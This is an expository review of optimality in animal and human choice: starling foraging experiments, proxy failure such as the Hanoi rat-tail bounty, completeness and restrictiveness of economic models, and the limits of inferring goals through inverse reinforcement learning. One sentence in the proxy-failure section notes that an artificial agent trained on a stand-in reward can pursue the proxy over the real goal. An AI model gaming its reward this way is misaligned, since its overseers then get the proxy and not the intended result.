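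In *To walk or to fly?*, Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik later tested energy payoffs on a different choice. Starlings could fly for food, which used a lot of energy and brought in a lot, or walk for it, which used less and brought in less. For each of 11 amounts of flying, the researchers adjusted the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference. At that balance point, both options should be worth the same to the bird, and different payoff measures predict different balance points. Suppose flying brings in 10 units of energy a minute and uses 4, and walking uses 2. To match flying, walking would have to bring in 10 units if the payoff is gross intake, 8 if it is net intake and 5 if it is efficiency, the ratio of energy gained to energy spent. The starlings' balance points strongly supported net intake.

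An animal can also follow a model's rule for one decision while breaking it for another. In *Foraging rate versus sociality in the starling Sturnus vulgaris*, Vásquez and Kacelnik (2000) asked whether starlings maximise something different in company or merely face different conditions. The policy that would have brought in the most food was the same with or without company. Yet the birds fed differently in company, which cut their rate of gain by about 24 per cent, a loss that a bird maximising its overall intake would have avoided. The marginal value theorem still predicted how they used the patches, but only when the researchers used the gain curves produced by the birds' altered feeding. Those curves already include the loss of food, so the good fit doesn't show that the birds were maximising their intake. They may have been giving up food for something else, such as the chance to watch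 their companions.

Changing the payoff is ad hoc if nobody measures the new payoff independently and it predicts nothing new. An economist who explained rejected offers by a taste for rejecting offers would only be renaming the result. The energy costs that Cowie added for his great tits were at least measurable, though he didn't measure them. Kacelnik's comparison was much stricter, since every payoff had to fit the same fixed gain curve at several distances. Even so, a payoff chosen because it fits best needs testing in a second experiment. If a researcher tried eight wrong payoffs, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fitted would be 57 per cent.

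### When the agent pursues the proxy

A researcher's choice of payoff measure doesn't affect how a starling behaves, but a proxy can affect behaviour when agents pursue it themselves or are rewarded based on it. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call the result proxy failure. In one of their examples, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 wanted fewer rats and paid residents a cent for each rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty.

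John and colleagues describe such cases in terms of a regulator (the officials) that has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). They argue that this always creates pressure that makes an imperfect proxy a worse guide to the goal, unless something in the system counteracts it. Nobody has to intend this, since a regulator can also be a peahen that chooses a mate by his display or an organism that uses sweetness to learn what to eat.

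Suppose an animal's choices of food correlate 0.9 with sweetness, and sweetness correlates 0.5 with nutritional value. If the animal detects nutrition only through sweetness, its choices correlate 0.45 with nutritional value. A model with sweetness as the payoff explains 81 per cent of the variance in its choices, and a model with nutrition as the payoff explains 20 per cent. The sweetness model better predicts what the animal will eat, but its success doesn't show that the animal eats well.

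If the researcher wanted to predict the animal's choices, nutrition was the wrong payoff to measure, but if she wanted to know whether the animal maximises its fitness, the optimality assumption is at fault, because the animal doesn't. Better measurement of the payoff will show that the behaviour was good all along when only the researcher uses a bad proxy. When the agent itself pursues a bad proxy, it will show how far the behaviour falls short.

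A proxy may also stop correlating with the goal once agents start to pursue the proxy. The number of tails was a good measure of the number of dead rats until the officials started paying for tails. Engineers face the same problem when they train an artificial agent on a reward that stands in for something harder to measure.

### Measurements that would separate the two faults

Researchers can test one part of the optimality assumption, consistency, without measuring any payoff. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) describes an experiment in which wild rufous hummingbirds chose among three kinds of flower that differed in how much their nectar varied. The birds preferred the less variable kind when offered two, but the intermediate kind when offered all three. No fixed set of values for the flowers can produce both choices, so changing the payoff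 measure can't explain them if each kind of flower keeps the same value throughout.

A defender of the optimality assumption can still argue that the third flower changed the value of the other two, perhaps by giving the bird information about its surroundings. Huneman and Martens think that redescribing the options this way removes many apparent violations. Without separate evidence that the bird uses the information, however, the new description is as ad hoc as a new payoff. Passing the consistency test also proves little about fitness, because an animal that always ate the sweetest food would pass even if other food were better for its fitness.

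Researchers could test the payoff measure by estimating an animal's trade-offs in one task and using them to predict its behaviour in another. The points at which a starling chooses walking and flying equally often show how it weighs energy spent against energy gained. A researcher could keep that weighting fixed and predict how long the same birds will stay in a patch of food, with no free parameters. If the prediction failed, the payoff measure would be a less likely explanation than before.

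The most direct test would be to change the behaviour. If starlings with chicks took more worms per trip than the number that is optimal in the model, an experimenter could set the dispenser to stop at that number for half the nests, let the other parents take what they like, and count the recruits from each group. More recruits from the restricted parents would mean that the birds had been behaving suboptimally, while fewer would mean that the model's payoff measure had left something out.

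Such an experiment would have to be very large to detect a small difference. In Alif and colleagues' sample, birds produced an average of 3.4 recruits in a lifetime, with a standard deviation of about the same size. Even if the experiment followed birds for their whole lives, detecting a 10 per cent difference would take about 1,500 birds in each group, and Lundy never had more than 241 adult sparrows during the study. A 50 per cent difference would take only about 60 in each group. To detect a much smaller difference than that, researchers would have to go back to a proxy, such as the chicks' weight, and check that chicks of a given weight are equally likely to survive in both groups.

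## How much of human choice rational models capture

Testing whether starlings maximise their fitness would take thousands of nests, but an experimenter can record tens of thousands of human decisions in a few weeks. Researchers can use that data to estimate how well the best possible model could predict people's choices, and then compare a particular model with that limit.

### Completeness

Suppose researchers ask people what sure sum of money they would accept in place of a gamble. A naive guess has an average squared error of 100, a model has 68, and the best possible predictor has 60, because people give different answers about the same gamble. The model removes only 32 per cent of the error, but no model could remove more than 40 per cent. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call the ratio of these two figures the model's completeness:

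completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

In this example it is 32/40, or 80 per cent.

Even the best possible model would have some error, because of irreducible noise. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate this minimum error with a lookup table. Suppose many people have priced the same 50 gambles. A computer splits their answers at random into ten parts, averages the answers to each gamble in nine of the parts, and uses this table of averages to predict the answers in the tenth. It repeats this until it has predicted each part once. The table contains no theory of behaviour, but with enough answers to each gamble, no rule based only on the prizes and the odds can do much better, because the average answer is the single guess with the smallest squared error.

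Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that lookup tables suit many laboratory experiments but few other data sets, because the same situation rarely recurs often enough outside the laboratory. For those other data sets, researchers train a flexible algorithm, such as a neural network, which can also learn from similar situations. If the algorithm misses some of the patterns, the models being tested will look more complete than they are. In the example, an algorithm that reduced the error only to 64 would raise the model's score from 80 to 89 per cent.

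### Lotteries, games and imaginary coins

Fudenberg and colleagues measured completeness for three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour and model | Error removed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing gambles: expected utility | 4% | 11% |
| Pricing gambles: prospect theory | 35% | 95% |
| First plays of games: cognitive hierarchy, two sets of games | 26% and 33% | 68% and 67% |
| Imitating a coin: better of two models | 0.3% | 14% |

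Of the four models, only expected utility is strictly rational. It assumes that a person assigns a utility to each sum of money and weights that utility by the sum's true probability. The other three are behavioural models, which economists and psychologists built to fit the ways people depart from rational choice.

The data on gambles came from 179 students in Zurich, who gave 8,906 answers. Prospect theory predicted these answers far better than expected utility did because it accounts for people misweighting probabilities. With the fitted parameters, people weight a 5 per cent chance of a prize as about 10 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as only about 70 per cent.

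The 11 per cent measures only what expected utility adds by allowing for attitudes to risk. The naive guess already assumed that people value a gamble at its average payout, as a rational person who didn't mind risk would, so the figure is not the share of people's valuations that rational choice explains. Suppose the naive guess were replaced by a cruder one, such as the same sum for every gamble, with an error of 500. If the other errors were unchanged, expected utility would be 92 per cent complete. It predicts that people pay more for better gambles, but accounts for very little of the predictable differences between the prices they pay and the average payout.

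The 11 per cent may also be slightly unfair to expected utility. The formula that Fudenberg and colleagues print doesn't convert expected utility back into money. If utility is the square root of money, an even chance of 100 francs or nothing has an expected utility of 5, but a person should accept 25 francs for it. Their printed formula for prospect theory also omits this step, but prospect theory has more parameters that can compensate.

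Prospect theory's prediction error is 65 per cent of the naive error, and nearly all of it arises because different people answer the same gamble differently. To do much better, a model would need information about the person answering. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to about 55, though they measured the lower figure on only some of the people and gambles.

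For games, the data were choices by people facing a game for the first time. Each player had three options, as in this example, where the payoffs are the same from the other player's side:

| Your choice | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 60 |

If both play A, neither gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but each gets only 40, compared with 80 if both played B. Against someone who chooses at random, C is the best option, with an average payoff of 63. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random players, and others choose the best reply to a mixture of these simpler types. In this game, and in every other game in the data, the model predicted that the most common choice would be the option with the highest average payoff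 against a random opponent.

That prediction was about two-thirds complete in two large sets of games. It was 97 per cent complete in 175 games where one option was much better than the others against a random opponent. The model mispredicted 28 per cent of choices in those games, and even the lookup table mispredicted 27 per cent. People are easier to predict when even a simple calculation shows that one option is clearly better.

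In the third task, people made up sequences of eight coin flips, and the models predicted the last flip from the first seven. If someone imitated a coin perfectly, the first seven flips would not help predict the eighth. The rational model therefore makes the same prediction as the naive guess, 50 per cent, and its completeness is zero by definition. Real people switch between heads and tails too often, and two models of this habit were 10 and 14 per cent complete. Even the lookup table removed only 2.4 per cent of the error, so the last flip was mostly unpredictable. But a table that used only the number of heads so far was 59 per cent complete, which suggests that the two models failed to capture a fairly simple pattern.

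### Nash equilibrium in 2,416 games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested how well Nash equilibrium, the standard rational prediction for games, predicts people's choices. They generated 2,416 games with two options for each player and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each option. As the upper limit on accuracy, Zhu and colleagues used a neural network trained on the same kind of data.

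Nash equilibrium was 22 per cent complete. The preprint, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), puts it at 24 per cent and gives the errors behind the scores:

| Model | Squared error | R² | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0875 | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.0269 | 71% | 76.5% |
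| One step of reasoning, with softmax choice and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 75% | 82% |
| Two steps, with separate beliefs about how error-prone others are | 0.0182 | 79% | 86% |
| The same, with both error rates varying by game | 0.0109 | 88% | 96% |
| The same, with steps of reasoning also varying by game | 0.0096 | 89% | 97% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 92% | 100% |

Measured by squared error, Nash equilibrium predicted choices less accurately than a constant guess that half the players would choose each option. Its completeness on that measure would be about minus 94 per cent. The preprint's figure of 24 per cent is based on R² alone. That R² is positive even though the predictions are worse than a constant guess, so it must behave like a squared correlation here.

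The two measures can disagree when a model predicts the right direction but the wrong value, as many optimality models of animal behaviour do. Suppose a model's equilibrium is for everyone to choose the top row, but only 70 per cent of people do. The model correctly predicts which row is more popular, but its squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for a guess of 50 per cent.

The neural network is only an approximate upper limit, but it seems to be a close one. Each game had about 39 decisions, so chance alone would leave a squared error of roughly 0.004 even if a model predicted the true probability of every choice. Measured against that limit, the one-step model would be about 79 per cent complete instead of 82.

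The better models still assume a good deal of rational choice. In the one-step model, a player assumes that the opponent chooses at random, works out which row then has the higher expected utility, and usually picks it. Nash equilibrium fails mainly because it also requires players to choose the best option every time and to predict correctly what others will do. Its low score therefore doesn't show that people ignore their payoffs.

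Defenders of Nash equilibrium can also object that the players had no practice, which many economists think people need before they reach an equilibrium. The bonus was at most 50 cents and depended on one randomly selected game, so a careless choice in any one game cost almost nothing on average. And the predictions treat money as utility, although some players may care what their opponents get. These objections limit the result to first plays for small sums, but people face many real decisions only once or a few times.

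### Departures that grow with complexity

The biggest single improvement on the one-step model came from letting the softmax parameter β, which sets how closely choices follow expected utility, vary from game to game. This raised completeness from 82 to 91 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that predict β and combined them into an index of complexity.

A game scores as simpler if one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff. It scores as more complex if a player needs more steps of reasoning to reach an equilibrium, if the payoffs vary widely, or if the options are hard to compare. For example, the options are easy to compare if the top row gives 10 points more whatever the opponent does. They are harder to compare if it gives 10 more against one of the opponent's moves and 10 less against the other, because the player has to judge which move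 is more likely.

Because Zhu and colleagues built the index to predict these departures, its success on the same games proves little. They therefore ran a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. Choices again followed expected utility less closely in the more complex games. People also took longer over those games and felt less sure of their choices, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so complexity accounted for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in each of these signs of difficulty.

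Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues had run a similar project on risky choice, published in 2021 as *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected choices between two gambles in almost 10,000 problems. For each theory, they used a neural network to find the best utility function instead of assuming a formula. They also used this approach to find the best way of distorting probabilities in theories that allow it.

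The best version of expected utility predicted choices less accurately than the best version of prospect theory, and both did worse than models in which the value of a gamble depends on the other gamble on offer. Peterson and colleagues' own model mixed two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that changed with the problem. It predicted choices about as well as a neural network with no theory built in.

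This is a more serious problem for rational models than an oddly shaped utility function, because no fixed set of values can explain it, just as none could explain the hummingbirds' choices of flower. It also makes prospect theory's 95 per cent less impressive, because the Zurich students priced 50 gambles one at a time, none with more than two outcomes, and so the experiment had few opportunities to show the theory failing.

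### Are choices consistent with any utility function?

Revealed-preference tests check for consistency by asking only whether some utility function could explain a person's choices.

Suppose a shopper has 12 euros a day for apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 euro and a pear 2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys 5 apples and 2 pears. Each day she passed up the other day's basket, although it would have cost only 9 euros. If her tastes are fixed and she prefers more fruit to less, no utility function can explain both choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from budgets like these fits some utility function if and only if it contains no such contradiction, including longer chains in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A.

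Almost everyone's choices contradict each other eventually, so economists measure how badly. For Afriat's efficiency index, they multiply every budget by the same fraction when checking what else the person could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction that leaves no contradiction, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper's contradiction disappears once her 12 euros shrink to 9, so her index is 0.75.

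In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues applied the index to more than 1,000 Dutch adults. Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, chosen with equal probability, would pay out. The average index was about 0.88. People whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income and other differences. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

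However, a high index does not by itself show that someone is maximising anything. Suppose a computer spends the shopper's money at random, with any number of apples from 0 to 12 equally likely on Monday and any number of pears from 0 to 12 equally likely on Tuesday. Its choices contradict each other only if it buys fewer than 4 apples on Monday and fewer than 4 pears on Tuesday, which has a one in nine chance of happening. The computer's average index would be about 0.98, higher than the Dutch average, and no pair of choices from these two budgets could score below 0.5.

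The test is harder to pass when more budgets cross each other, because each crossing is another chance for a contradiction. An index therefore means little unless it is compared with the results of random choice. The Dutch participants faced 25 budgets and did much better than simulated random choosers facing budgets of the same kind.

A person can be consistent and still choose badly, like the animal that always eats the sweetest food. Someone who puts everything into the left-hand account, whatever the exchange rate, maximises the money in that account. But if the same budget buys 50 euros on the left or 100 on the right, and each account is equally likely to pay, this person gives up half the possible payout without improving the chance of being paid.

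### Restrictiveness

Simulating random choices shows whether a consistency test could have failed, and a similar method can be applied to models with a formula. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) generate random data sets that meet only basic conditions, such as people preferring better gambles to worse ones. They fit a model to each data set and divide its error by the error of the naive guess. The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness. A model that can fit any of the data sets perfectly scores 0, and one that never does better than the naive guess scores 1.

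Subtracting restrictiveness from 1 gives the model's average completeness on invented data, which one can compare with its completeness on real data. The table's figures for gambles cover only gambles with gains.

| Model | Restrictiveness | Completeness, invented data | Completeness, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles: prospect theory, three parameters | 0.29 | 71% | 95% |
| Gambles: prospect theory, probability weighting only | 0.49 | 51% | 91% |
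| Gambles: expected utility | 0.81 | 19% | 18% |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy | 0.92 | 9% | 44% |
| Games: one step of reasoning with softmax choice | 0.93 | 7% | 73% |

Prospect theory's score of 95 per cent on real answers is less impressive given that it averages 71 per cent on invented ones. Its three parameters let it fit most ways of pricing two-outcome gambles. Removing the parameter for the shape of the utility function makes the model much more restrictive but hardly reduces its fit to real answers, so most of its useful explanatory power comes from its account of how people distort probabilities.

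Expected utility, by contrast, rules out a great deal, but it fits real people no better than it fits random answers. On these gambles, its one parameter captures almost nothing specific to human behaviour beyond what the average payout already captures.

The one-step model of games comes out best on this comparison. It has one parameter and fits invented data very badly, yet it is 73 per cent complete on real choices. Adding softmax choice to the full cognitive hierarchy gives almost the same fit to real choices, with a restrictiveness of only 0.82. (The cognitive hierarchy's 44 per cent is lower than its earlier score because here it had to predict the share of people choosing each option, not just the most common choice.)

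Restrictiveness depends on how the random data are generated. With slightly different distributions, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. On gambles with three outcomes it was 0.50, so the theory rules out more when the gambles are more varied. Fudenberg and colleagues don't combine restrictiveness and completeness into a single ranking, which would seem to require deciding how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory.

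### Do simple rational models transfer better?

Defenders of rational models often argue that flexible models predict better only on the kind of data used to fit them. Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more valuable than one that is highly accurate in a single setting.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted models to how one group of people priced gambles, then used them to predict prices in other experiments with different people and gambles. Machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same experiment, but worse on new experiments. This supports models with a psychological or economic structure, but the economic models included prospect theory, a behavioural model, so it isn't evidence that rational models transfer better than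 behavioural ones.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, comes closer to that comparison. She predicts the Zurich students' answers using parameters drawn at random from the range that a meta-analysis of earlier research makes plausible, rather than parameters fitted to those answers. This tests what each theory would have predicted in advance.

With parameters from the literature, expected utility, the rational model, kept 85 per cent of its fitted completeness, and prospect theory kept 66 per cent. Disappointment aversion, a model in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, kept only 3 per cent. Expected utility kept a larger share than prospect theory, but of a much lower fitted score. If Einsiedler's fitted scores are close to those in the table above, prospect theory would be about 63 per cent complete with these parameters,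 and expected utility about 15 per cent.

Her method probably understates how well a theory would predict in practice, because a researcher would use a typical set of parameters instead of a random one, and averaging the predictions can only reduce the expected squared error. On the other hand, the Zurich results have been public since 2010, and if the meta-analysis includes them, the parameters are not entirely independent of the answers they are used to predict.

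Einsiedler also finds that fixing the parameters in advance removes the apparent trade-off between flexibility and fit. Prospect theory's formula allows many patterns of behaviour, but earlier research has narrowed its parameters so much that the version economists accept rules out most of them. This version is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and predicts far better.

For games, the evidence so far doesn't favour the rational model either. Zhu and colleagues fitted their models to the first experiment and used them to predict the 500 games of the second. The one-step model had a squared error of 0.020, about the same as before, while the model in which all the parameters vary by game still did better, with an error of 0.008. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because the same procedure generated both sets of games. Nash equilibrium has no parameters to fit, so it couldn't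 have overfitted the first experiment, but its error on the second was 0.168, almost exactly the same as before.

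## Inferring a goal from behaviour that is not optimal

The models of choice discussed so far predict behaviour from a payoff. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse and infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to supply a reward function from which a machine could learn to do a task well.

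Engineers who want a car to imitate good drivers can use any reward function that leads to good driving, whether or not the drivers had it in mind. But Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who wants to find out what a person is trying to achieve has to infer the right reward function.

To infer a goal from behaviour, a researcher needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how goals turn into actions. Most methods use one of three models: the agent always takes the best action, it chooses better actions with higher probability (softmax choice), or it maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied (the "maximal causal entropy" model). In all three, the agent is optimal, apart from some randomness in the last two.

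### What a 73 per cent preference reveals

Suppose an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time. Under softmax choice, the odds of picking A are exp(β × d), where d is how much better A is than B. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is 1, so

β × d = 1

The data fix this product and nothing else.

| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
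| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 |

If β is positive, A is better than B, but we don't know by how much. If β is negative, the agent tends to pick what it likes less, so B is better. Observing more choices between A and B would only give a more precise estimate of the 73 per cent rate at which the agent picks A. Adding a third option doesn't reveal the sign of β either. If the agent picks A over C 88 per cent of the time, A's advantage over C is twice its advantage over B, but both advantages could still be negative.

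### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is much more general than the sign of β. They describe an agent by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, the rule for what the agent does in each situation.

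Take a beginner at chess who loses most of his games. Each row of the table predicts every one of his moves.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pursues its reward but overlooks threats | Winning |
| Pursues the opposite of its reward and overlooks the same threats | Losing |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move he in fact makes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move he in fact makes, 0 for any other |
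| Makes these moves whatever the reward | None |

Because a planner can ignore its reward function, every possible reward function fits the beginner's behaviour with some planner.

The other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If two reward functions make the same actions optimal in one environment, an observer can often tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in others. Watching the player in more situations doesn't help here, because each row of the table already covers what the player would do in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

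The choice of row doesn't affect predictions of the beginner's next move. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data can separate two theories with identical predictions. But a coach who wants to help him needs to know whether he wants to win. A helper with no information about the reward can't rule out falling at least half as far short of the best outcome as the worst possible helper would. Suppose one of two buttons gives a person 1 unit and the other gives nothing. A helper who doesn't know which is which can do no better than toss a coin, which on average gives the person half a unit less than the right button would.

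### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that choosing by this measure leads to the wrong pairs.

Suppose the shortest program for the beginner's policy takes 1,000 bits. A short routine can compute the policy from a planner and a reward function, so no pair that fits the policy can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The pairs in the last three rows of the table add almost nothing to the policy, so each might take 1,030 bits. A sensible account also has to record which of his moves are mistakes and how bad they are, which might bring it to 1,300 bits. Under the usual rule, which halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit, the sensible account is initially 2²⁷⁰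 times less probable than each of the empty ones.

Simplicity does not separate the first two rows either, because "choose the move with the highest score for winning" is about as long as "choose the move with the lowest score for losing".

Most of this argument is proven, up to small constants that depend on the programming language, but the claim that a sensible account must be much longer than the policy is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this bias for each person and product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone probably doesn't determine which ones are.

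The conjecture is much less plausible for a chess program that searches for winning moves. "Search this way, and aim to win" is probably the shortest description of everything the program does. The empty accounts would have to contain that description and would be slightly longer, so simplicity would favour the sensible account. But simplicity still wouldn't distinguish a program that aims to win from one that aims to lose but acts against that aim.

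### Assumptions that escape the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong.

One such assumption is that the agent likes money. Suppose an experimenter adds a payment worth 1 unit to option B in the example above. An agent with β = 1 will then pick A 50 per cent of the time, one with β = 2 will pick it 27 per cent of the time, and one with β = −1 will pick it 88 per cent of the time. The experimenter could therefore work out both β and how much the agent prefers A from its response to a single payment. But an agent that dislikes money and pursues the opposite of what it likes would respond exactly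 like the agent with β = 1, so the experiment works only if the experimenter rules that agent out beforehand.

Other assumptions identify the reward function, but only if the observer already knows how the agent chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues, who showed that such an observer can identify the rewards exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation. This assumption, which is like knowing the value of doing nothing, fixes the level of the rewards.

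The most common assumption, that people are rational apart from random errors, takes little computation and is often useful, but it treats any repeated mistake as a preference. If a player overlooks the same threat in every game, a softmax model, which makes this assumption, will infer that the player wants to lose the piece, and more data will only strengthen that inference.

### Which errors an inference can survive

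No behavioural model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the inferred goal is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for an observer with unlimited data, using two standards of success. Under the looser one, the inferred reward function must have the same best policies as the true one. Under the stricter one, it must rank all policies in the same order.

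| Assumed behaviour | Errors it survives: same best policies | Errors it survives: same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and it fails even if the assumption is true |
| Softmax | Any, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often | A wrong β, provided that the true β is positive |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus for variety |

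If an agent never makes mistakes, its choices reveal only which option it likes best. An agent that makes random mistakes also reveals how it ranks the other options, provided it picks its second choice more often than its third.

An observer who assumes softmax can infer the right order for a person's options but the wrong preferences between gambles on them. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 2 and 0 to someone who picks them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and who would do so whatever the gaps in value. With β = 1, the observer infers that A is worth 0.69 more than B and B is worth 1.10 more than C, which is the right order. But the observer will also think the person prefers B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, because the inferred average value of the coin toss is only 0.90 above C. The coin toss is actually worth 5 on average, while B is worth 2.

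None of the three models is robust to the observer's errors about the discount rate (how much less the agent values a reward that arrives one step later) or about how actions change the environment. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error of this kind would do little harm, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. The paper measures the distance between reward functions from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. However small either error is, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

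An agent might value tomorrow's rewards at 95 per cent of today's while an observer assumes 96 per cent. The agent behaves as if some option is worth 1 unit to it. One reward function that fits is a loss of 1,000 today and a gain of 1,042.71 tomorrow, because 0.96 × 1,042.71 − 1,000 = 1. At the agent's true rate, the same reward function makes the option worth −9.4. It therefore fits the behaviour perfectly at the assumed rate but leads to the wrong choice once someone corrects the rate. A smaller error in the rate would need larger gains and losses to produce the same reversal, but the behaviour does not limit their size.

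Small errors in measuring the behaviour can be just as damaging. With β = 1, an agent that prefers A by 0.01 units picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one that prefers B by 0.01 units picks A 49.75 per cent of the time. It would take about 160,000 choices to tell with reasonable confidence whether an agent picks A more or less than half the time. An agent that prefers A by a full unit and has a β of 0.01 behaves in exactly the same way as the first agent, so a small measurement error could get a strong preference backwards as well as a weak one.

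These worst cases show that an inference can go badly wrong, not that it usually will. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who knows enough about the likely rewards can rule some of them out, for instance if the observer knows that nobody is moving sums of 1,000 around. They cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavioural model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate could reduce those errors. Skalse and Abate advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, checking the reward functions it produces and perhaps combining it with other sources of data.

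Observers can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Someone who hasn't heard about a bus strike will think that a commuter who drives that day dislikes buses. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for the inference.

### Allowing for planning mistakes

Before 2025, researchers tried two ways of making behavioural models more accurate. The first was to build a known bias into the model. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 and 2016 for people who plan only a few steps ahead and for people who discount the future hyperbolically, valuing a reward at roughly its size divided by (1 + delay).

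Suppose cake is worth 5 immediately, and salad is worth 8 but only the next day. At the counter, a hyperbolic discounter values the cake at 5 and the salad at 8/2, or 4, and takes the cake. When ordering a week ahead, the same person values the cake at 5/8 and the salad at 8/9, and chooses the salad. An observer who assumes random errors and sees the person choose each equally often will conclude that the person likes them equally. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can recover the preference for salad and explain both choices. This method works only for biases that researchers already know and can describe with a formula.

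The second way was to learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a flexible planner to reproduce the behaviour of simulated agents with systematic biases. They found that learning the biases might be possible if they kept the learned planner close to optimal, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But they tested this only on simple simulated problems, with no human data, and the planning software of the time wasn't good enough to make it practical.

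More recent systems are often more flexible about what an agent believes than about how it chooses. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal and its possibly mistaken beliefs together, but still assumes softmax choice with a positive β. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a program that proposes a model of the agent, including which beliefs and goals matter, and adjusts it as it goes, but the program also assumes that the agent acts rationally given those beliefs and goals. Mistaken beliefs can explain many apparent errors, such as walking to a shop that has closed, but they can't explain why a person chooses the cake despite knowing that the salad is better.

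*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes no assumption about the pattern of the agents' errors. The observer sets a limit in advance on how far each agent may fall short of the best possible reward, then finds every reward function under which all the agents stay within their limits.

For instance, two taxi drivers have the same goal, which gives speed a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w. The first takes a route that scores 10 for speed and 4 for comfort instead of one that scores 4 and 10. If he chose optimally, w is at least 0.5. The second takes a route that scores 2 and 9 instead of one that scores 8 and 5. If she chose optimally, w is at most 0.4, so no weight fits both drivers. If the first driver's choice may fall short of the best by up to 2 points and the second's by up to 1, then w lies between 0.33 and 0.5. That range is correct only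 if the limits on the shortfalls are. The observer can't infer those limits from the behaviour, because a driver with the opposite goal who fell far short of it could make the same choice.

### Predicting a perfect maximiser in a new environment

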